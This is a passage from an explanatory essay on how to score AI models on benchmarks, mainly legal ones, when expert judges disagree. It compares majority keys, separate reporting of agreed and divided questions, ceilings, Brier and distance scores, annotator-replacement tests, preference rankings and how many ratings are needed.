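- Model D gets every unanimous question right and guesses on the divided ones. It is always certain too.

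The table gives the average result over many such tests.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with one randomly chosen judge | 92% | 92% | 84% | 90% |
| Match with the majority of all judges | 100% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Match on the 80 unanimous questions | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Match with one judge on the 20 divided questions | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Match with one judge, divided by the ceiling | 100% | 100% | 91.3% | 97.8% |
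| Any defensible answer counts | 100% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Distance from the judges' split (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

### One judge's answer or the majority's

Benchmark builders often ask several experts, record the majority's answer, and report the share of questions on which the model matches it. In the example, C scores 92% and D scores 90% by this method. Scored against one judge's answer, D gets 90% and C gets 84%. C leads under the majority method because it gets a full point on every divided question, although 40% of judges reject its answer. Those points outweigh its eight mistakes on questions that no judge got wrong.

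If the answer key were the majority vote of three judges, C would score 85% and D would still score 90%. C moves ahead only when the panel reaches about 40 members.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, prove that scoring against the experts' majority answer can reverse the ranking of two models. They recommend scoring the model against each expert separately and averaging the scores, which gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model agrees with a randomly chosen expert. Adding experts makes the estimate less variable without changing what it measures.

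Their advice applies only if the question has no single right answer, or if a mistake on an obvious question is worse than a mistake on a borderline one. Otherwise, the score should depend only on the true answers. Resnick and colleagues show that without those answers, no panel of any size reliably gives the correct score, and that a panel of three can rank two models in the wrong order when a single expert would have ranked them correctly. They think such situations are uncommon, but law may be one. On Dworkin's view, nearly every legal question has a right answer, though nobody can look it up. A tenant who wrongly loses a deposit also loses the same money whether the question was easy or hard.

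### Dropping or separating the divided questions

A builder can avoid choosing between answer keys by removing the questions that divide judges. On the 80 that remain, C's mistakes are obvious, but D looks perfect and A can't be distinguished from B. The benchmark also loses the questions on which lawyers might most want help.

Identifying the questions to remove requires several opinions on each one, and a panel of only a few judges will miss many splits. Three judges will all agree 28% of the time on a question that divides judges 60 to 40, so five or six of the 20 divided questions would stay in the test. On about one of those, all three judges would have given the minority's answer.

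Reporting the two groups separately gives more information from the same opinions. C scores 90% on the unanimous questions and 60% on the divided ones, while D scores 100% and 50%. The results for the unanimous questions deserve more weight here, because the ten-point gap on the 20 divided questions is only two answers and could easily be luck.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting scores separately by level of expert agreement and gives formulas for the score to expect from a human expert at each level. If the key holds the majority's answer and each expert gives that answer with probability p, an individual expert's expected accuracy is p on a single question and the average of p over a whole benchmark. For example, if p is 100% on 80% of the questions and 60% on the rest, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60%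 = 92%.

That happens to equal the ceiling in the example, but it is the score a typical judge would get against the majority's answers. Elangovan and colleagues write that low agreement limits the expected accuracy of any classifier, but model A scores 100% against the same answers.

Expected F1 is 2mp/(2mp + 1 − p), where p is the probability that an expert follows the majority and m is the share of questions whose answer is yes. If experts follow the majority 90% of the time and half the answers are yes, an expert should score 0.90. If only one answer in a hundred is yes, the same expert should score 0.15, because false alarms among the 99 noes far outnumber the correct yeses. A benchmark that asks models to find a rare contract clause could therefore give a careful lawyer a very low F1.

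Elangovan and colleagues tested their approach on 500 chest X-rays. The majority vote of five radiologists served as the answer key, and three other radiologists and several AI models then read the same images. One task was to spot support devices, such as tubes. On the 345 images where the five radiologists agreed, the other three had an F1 of 0.98 and Gemini 3 had 0.76. On the 50 images where the five split three to two, the other three had 0.72 and Gemini 3 had 0.75. Testing only on disputed images would therefore have made the model look as good as a radiologist.

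Their example of a misleading overall score is weaker. In detecting enlarged hearts, Gemini 3 was two points behind the radiologists overall but 35 points behind on the 162 images where all five agreed. Only six of those images showed an enlarged heart, so a few images account for the whole gap. On plain accuracy, Gemini 3 was six points behind overall and seven points behind on the agreed images.

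Comparisons between models were also unreliable on divided questions. The older Gemini 2.5 looked better than Gemini 3 on images that split the experts three to two, and worse on images they agreed on. The paper advises against drawing conclusions from an overall score below 80% on yes/no tasks, and asks researchers to report the number of experts who answered, the number of questions and the share of yes answers for each group.

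Low scores on questions that people disagree on are common outside medicine too. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes ChaosNLI, a language test with 100 human answers per question, on which models scored almost perfectly where people agreed and no better than chance where they disagreed.

### Dividing the score by the ceiling

Dividing a score by the ceiling gives the share of the achievable score that a model reached. C's 84% becomes 91.3% and D's 90% becomes 97.8%. This makes benchmarks with different ceilings easier to compare, since a score of 84% is poor when the ceiling is 99% but good when it is 85%. But the adjusted score doesn't show which kinds of questions a model gets wrong. All of D's shortfall comes from questions that divide judges, while all of C's comes from questions on which they agree.

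The score and the ceiling must also use the same kind of answer key. C matches the majority of judges on 92% of questions, and the ceiling for matching one random judge is 92%. Dividing the score by the ceiling gives 100%, so C seems to have reached the limit despite making eight plain mistakes. To prevent this, Inoshita defines separate rules for keys made from one random annotator, a majority vote and soft labels, and states in every results table which rule applies.

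The ceiling is uncertain. In the example, two judges disagree on 9.6% of questions. That rate alone is consistent with a ceiling anywhere from 90.4% to 94.9%, so D's adjusted score could be anywhere from 94.8% to 99.6%.

Inoshita adds another precaution by splitting each question's annotators into two groups, one to estimate the ceiling and the other to score the model. If the same few votes were used for both purposes, a chance pattern in them would affect the ceiling and the score together.

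### Comparing probabilities with soft labels

A and B give the same answers, so none of the methods so far can distinguish them. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that a model that is certain about an ambiguous case misrepresents reality. A lawyer deciding whether to settle would want to know that four judges in ten would rule the other way, and only B's probabilities show this.

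The Brier score takes the model's probability for yes, subtracts 1 if the recorded answer is yes or 0 if it is no, squares the result and averages over all questions. Lower scores are better. On a divided question, model A gives a probability of 1 to an answer that is right 60% of the time, so its average score is 0.4. Model B gives that answer a probability of 0.6, so its average is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Both score zero on the unanimous questions, which make up 80% of the test, so A scores 0.080 overall and B scores 0.048.

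When a share p of judges would say yes and the model gives a probability q, the expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The model's answer affects only the first term, so the best expected score without knowing the judge is p(1 − p), which is above zero whenever judges disagree. This minimum averages 0.048 over the example, which is B's score.

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) calculates the score by averaging the squared differences over the possible answers, which gives the figures above for yes/no questions. Other versions sum them instead, which doubles the figures. *The Ghost Annotator* also compares the model with each annotator's own label rather than a combined one, as Resnick and colleagues advise.

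Cross-entropy penalizes false certainty more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the average of −log(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the recorded answer. B scores 0.135. A gave a probability of zero to about eight of the recorded answers, so its score is infinite. If A had given 99% instead of 100% throughout, it would have scored 0.38, and with 99.9% it would have scored 0.55. A few mistaken labels in the answer key could therefore ruin the score of a model that was confident and right. The Brier score limits this effect because each question adds at most 1 to the total before averaging.

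If the builder has many opinions on each question, they can compare the model's probabilities directly with the judges' split. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) uses total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between the two sets of probabilities. Many textbooks halve this sum. On a divided question, A puts 100% on an answer that 60% of judges support and 0% on one that 40% support, so its distance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Averaged over 100 questions, the distance is 0.16 for A and zero for B.

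Pandita and colleagues also count wins, the number of questions on which one model is closer to the judges than the other. On average C beats D by ten wins to eight, because D guesses the minority's answer on ten divided questions and C is wrong on only eight unanimous ones. Yet C's total distance is much larger, 0.32 against 0.20. Counting wins gives a plain mistake the same weight as a poor guess on a close question.

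Distances, like accuracy, are more informative when reported separately for agreed and divided questions. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) compared models trained on soft labels with models trained on single answers. It measured their distance from human opinion with KL divergence, which is related to cross-entropy. The models trained on soft labels did clearly better on the images that divided people and mostly about the same on the others. An overall average had concealed this difference.

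Xu and colleagues, who collected the split votes at the European Court of Human Rights, add that a model can estimate its own accuracy well and still fail to identify the cases that divide judges. In the example, a model that gave the majority's answer with a probability of 92% on every question would be right exactly as often as its probabilities implied. Its Brier score would be 0.074, slightly better than A's but much worse than B's, because its probability would be too low on 80 questions and much too high on 20.

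*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) notes that models used to grade benchmark answers can closely match people's combined judgments without reflecting how much people disagree. It proposes correcting this by adjusting a model's internal calculations instead of its final output.

Matching the judges' split is different from giving good answers, as *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* points out. A and B would tell a client to take the same side on every question. Soft labels also preserve judges' mistakes. If judges split on the 20 questions because 40% of the judges haven't heard of a new statute, the right answer is certain, but a model that gives it a probability of 60% still gets the best Brier score.

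### Accepting any defensible answer and grading the reasons

If the law leaves a question open, accepting either answer may be the fairest way to score it. Xu and colleagues found that judges at the European Court of Human Rights can often justify more than one outcome, because the Convention's drafters deliberately used flexible wording that judges could adapt to national circumstances. If both answers to the 20 divided questions are accepted, model C scores 92% and the other three models score 100%.

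The weakness of this method is that D gets a perfect score despite knowing nothing about the divided questions. A grader can address this by also asking for reasons and giving the point only when they support the answer. If D can give good reasons for half its guesses, its score falls to 90%, while C stays at 92% if it can defend all its answers on the divided questions. Which one should rank higher depends on whether the user cares more about plain mistakes or weak arguments, so it is better to report the two separately.

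Grading the reasons for an answer reintroduces disagreement between graders. The lawyers in JudgmentBench, for example, gave the same answers quite different rubric scores. Someone also has to decide which answers are defensible, and counting votes is a poor guide. In the deposit case, a rule that accepted any answer supported by half the judges would have excluded the only one the statute allowed. A lower threshold would accept answers that result from simple oversights. Lawyers who check the legal sources can do better, but on Dworkin's view they would still credit some wrong answers.

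Judges disagree on some questions only because the questions omit a fact, such as which circuit's law applies. The evaluation's builder should add the fact instead of accepting both answers.

### Whether the model could replace one expert

Another approach is to compare the model with individual experts instead of a fixed standard. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that needs at least three experts and usually 50 to 100 questions:

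1. Leave out one expert and, for each question, find the share of the remaining experts who agree with the model and the share who agree with the expert left out.
2. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as that expert, and how often the expert does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test statistically whether the model's rate is higher than the expert's rate minus a margin. The margin allows for the fact that models are cheaper, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
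4. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

They prove that the best possible model on this test gives the majority's answer, so A and B would tie for first place. The margin for experts is generous, however. Suppose three judges answer all 100 questions in the example. C would do at least as well as the judge left out on about 91% of questions, and the judge would do at least as well as C on 97%. This six-point gap is well within the 20-point margin, so C would normally pass even though it got eight questions wrong on which every judge agreed. With the crowd-worker margin, C would usually fail.

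Courts could rarely run this procedure, because it requires the same judges to answer every question. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws three human answers to each question, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. The model passes if it increases disagreement by less than 10%, after allowing for chance.

This version would catch C. In the example, two judges disagree on 9.6% of questions. If C replaced one of three judges, the average pair would disagree on 13.9%, an increase of 44%. With D the figure would be 9.9%, an increase of 3%, and with A it would fall to 8.5%. These are averages, and on 100 questions even A could fail by chance. The calculation also assumes that yes and no are equally common.

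Omar and colleagues tried the test with 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each model. One dataset had answers from an independent source, which made it possible to check the test's results. Eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

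Passing the test means little when experts barely agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once chance-corrected agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. They also found that a model which shared the views of a minority of annotators rarely passed, so one that followed a well-reasoned dissenting school of thought would probably fail. The test also needs three independent answers per question, and votes on an appeals panel don't qualify because the judges have conferred.

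Resnick and colleagues express the same comparison as rater equivalence, the size of the smallest expert panel that would outscore the model. In the example, one judge's answer matches another's 90.4% of the time, and the majority of three judges matches a fourth judge's answer 90.6% of the time. D, at 90%, scores just below one judge, C scores far below, and no panel of any size could outscore A. Because one judge and an unlimited panel differ by only 1.6 points, a small error in measuring a model's score would greatly change its rater equivalence.

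### Ranking models by preference

For open-ended work, a builder can do without an answer key by showing experts two models' answers to the same question and asking which is better. In the example, suppose each judge prefers the answer they would have given themselves. C and D give different answers to 18 questions on average. Eight of these are unanimous questions, on which every judge prefers D's answer. On the other ten, 60% of judges prefer C's. D therefore wins 12 comparisons and C wins six.

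Ranking systems usually give each model a single strength and assume that its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths. D beats C by 12 to 6, so D is rated twice as strong as C. A beats D by 6 to 4, so A is rated one and a half times as strong as D and three times as strong as C. A should then beat C three times in four, but it wins all eight of the comparisons in which they differ. A single number can't represent both C's plain mistakes and D's guesses.

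A ranking also doesn't show how good the best model is. If every model relied on a repealed statute, none would lose a comparison because of it. People also agree much less about preferences than about facts. Omar and colleagues found that agreement was below 0.2 in most of the datasets that recorded people's preferences between AI outputs. Those outputs were mainly images, video and speech, so lawyers comparing memos may agree more. Preferences can also favor longer outputs, as they did in JudgmentBench.

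### How many experts to ask

Most of these methods require several opinions on each question, and each opinion costs money. Pandita and colleagues point out that the usual practice of collecting three to five per question comes from research on training models, where the aim is to find one usable label. They simulated comparisons between a model that answered just as the human raters did and one whose answers contained random noise. They varied the number of questions and of ratings per question to see when a statistical test could tell the two apart.

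Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, explain that the best way to divide a fixed number of ratings between questions and raters depends on the score. Adding questions is generally better for measuring how often a model matches the majority, while adding raters is better for measuring whether it reflects the range of opinion. In each of the five datasets they used, 1,000 ratings were enough for at least one scoring method. The design that needed the fewest ratings in total almost always had more than ten per question.

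Measuring the range of opinion on a question takes more than three raters. If judges overall split 60 to 40, three judges chosen at random will all agree 28% of the time, while ten will all agree less than 1% of the time. If the split is 90 to 10, even ten judges will all agree about a third of the time.

The figure of 1,000 is probably too low for law. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that the earlier simulations underestimated the uncertainty because they treated every rating as independent, when in practice the same people rate many items and carry their leanings from one to the next. For social media comments that groups of people rated in batches of 20, accounting for this dependence raised the number of ratings needed to compare models on majority accuracy from 500 to 2,500.

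In those comparisons, the weaker model also had 30% of its answers disturbed at random. The top three models on LegalBench are within 0.3 points of one another, and telling them apart would take far more ratings. At the 4.7 minutes that lawyers typically spent on each rubric score in JudgmentBench, 1,000 ratings would take about 78 hours of expensive lawyer time.

### Ceilings as excuses

The main objection to ceilings is that they can excuse real mistakes. A company selling model C could report that it reached 91% of the achievable score, or 100% if it mixed up the two kinds of key. Either figure would lead readers to think that most of the points C lost were due to disagreement between judges, even though C gets a tenth of the clearest questions wrong.

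A model can score exactly at the ceiling and still make errors that the score doesn't reveal. Suppose a model misses four of the 80 unanimous questions but has seen the recorded answers to ten of the 20 divided ones in its training data. It will get 76 unanimous questions right, plus those ten and six of the other ten, for a total of 92%. Resnick and colleagues give a similar example with a key in which 10% of the answers are wrong. A model that is always right scores 90%, and so does a model that is right only 80% of the time if it repeats every mistake in the key.

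In the French study of implicit citations, the best system made most of its mistakes on pairs that the first two experts had labeled the same way.

A ceiling should supplement the ordinary results, not replace them. A report on a model should give its raw score, an interval for the ceiling and the number of errors on questions where experts agree. For C, that would be 84%, a ceiling of 90.4% to 94.9%, and 8 errors on 80 agreed questions. For D, it would be 90%, the same ceiling, and no errors on 80. Readers who saw both reports would not attribute C's shortfall to disagreement. D could still make errors on agreed questions, because a model with no errors on 80 questions could have a true error rate of almost 4%.

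Inoshita proposes a stricter rule for claiming that a model has reached a given share of the ceiling. The claim must hold at the least favourable end of every estimate, including the estimate that attributes the most disagreement to carelessness. Otherwise the researcher may report only a range.

Courts usually supply one ruling per case, so a benchmark made from rulings doesn't show which questions lawyers agree on. Its builder could ask five lawyers to answer a random sample of 200 questions, then use their answers to estimate the ceiling and count a model's errors on the questions where the lawyers agree. Someone should check these apparent errors against the law before counting them, because lawyers can share a mistake, as the first two judges did in the deposit case.
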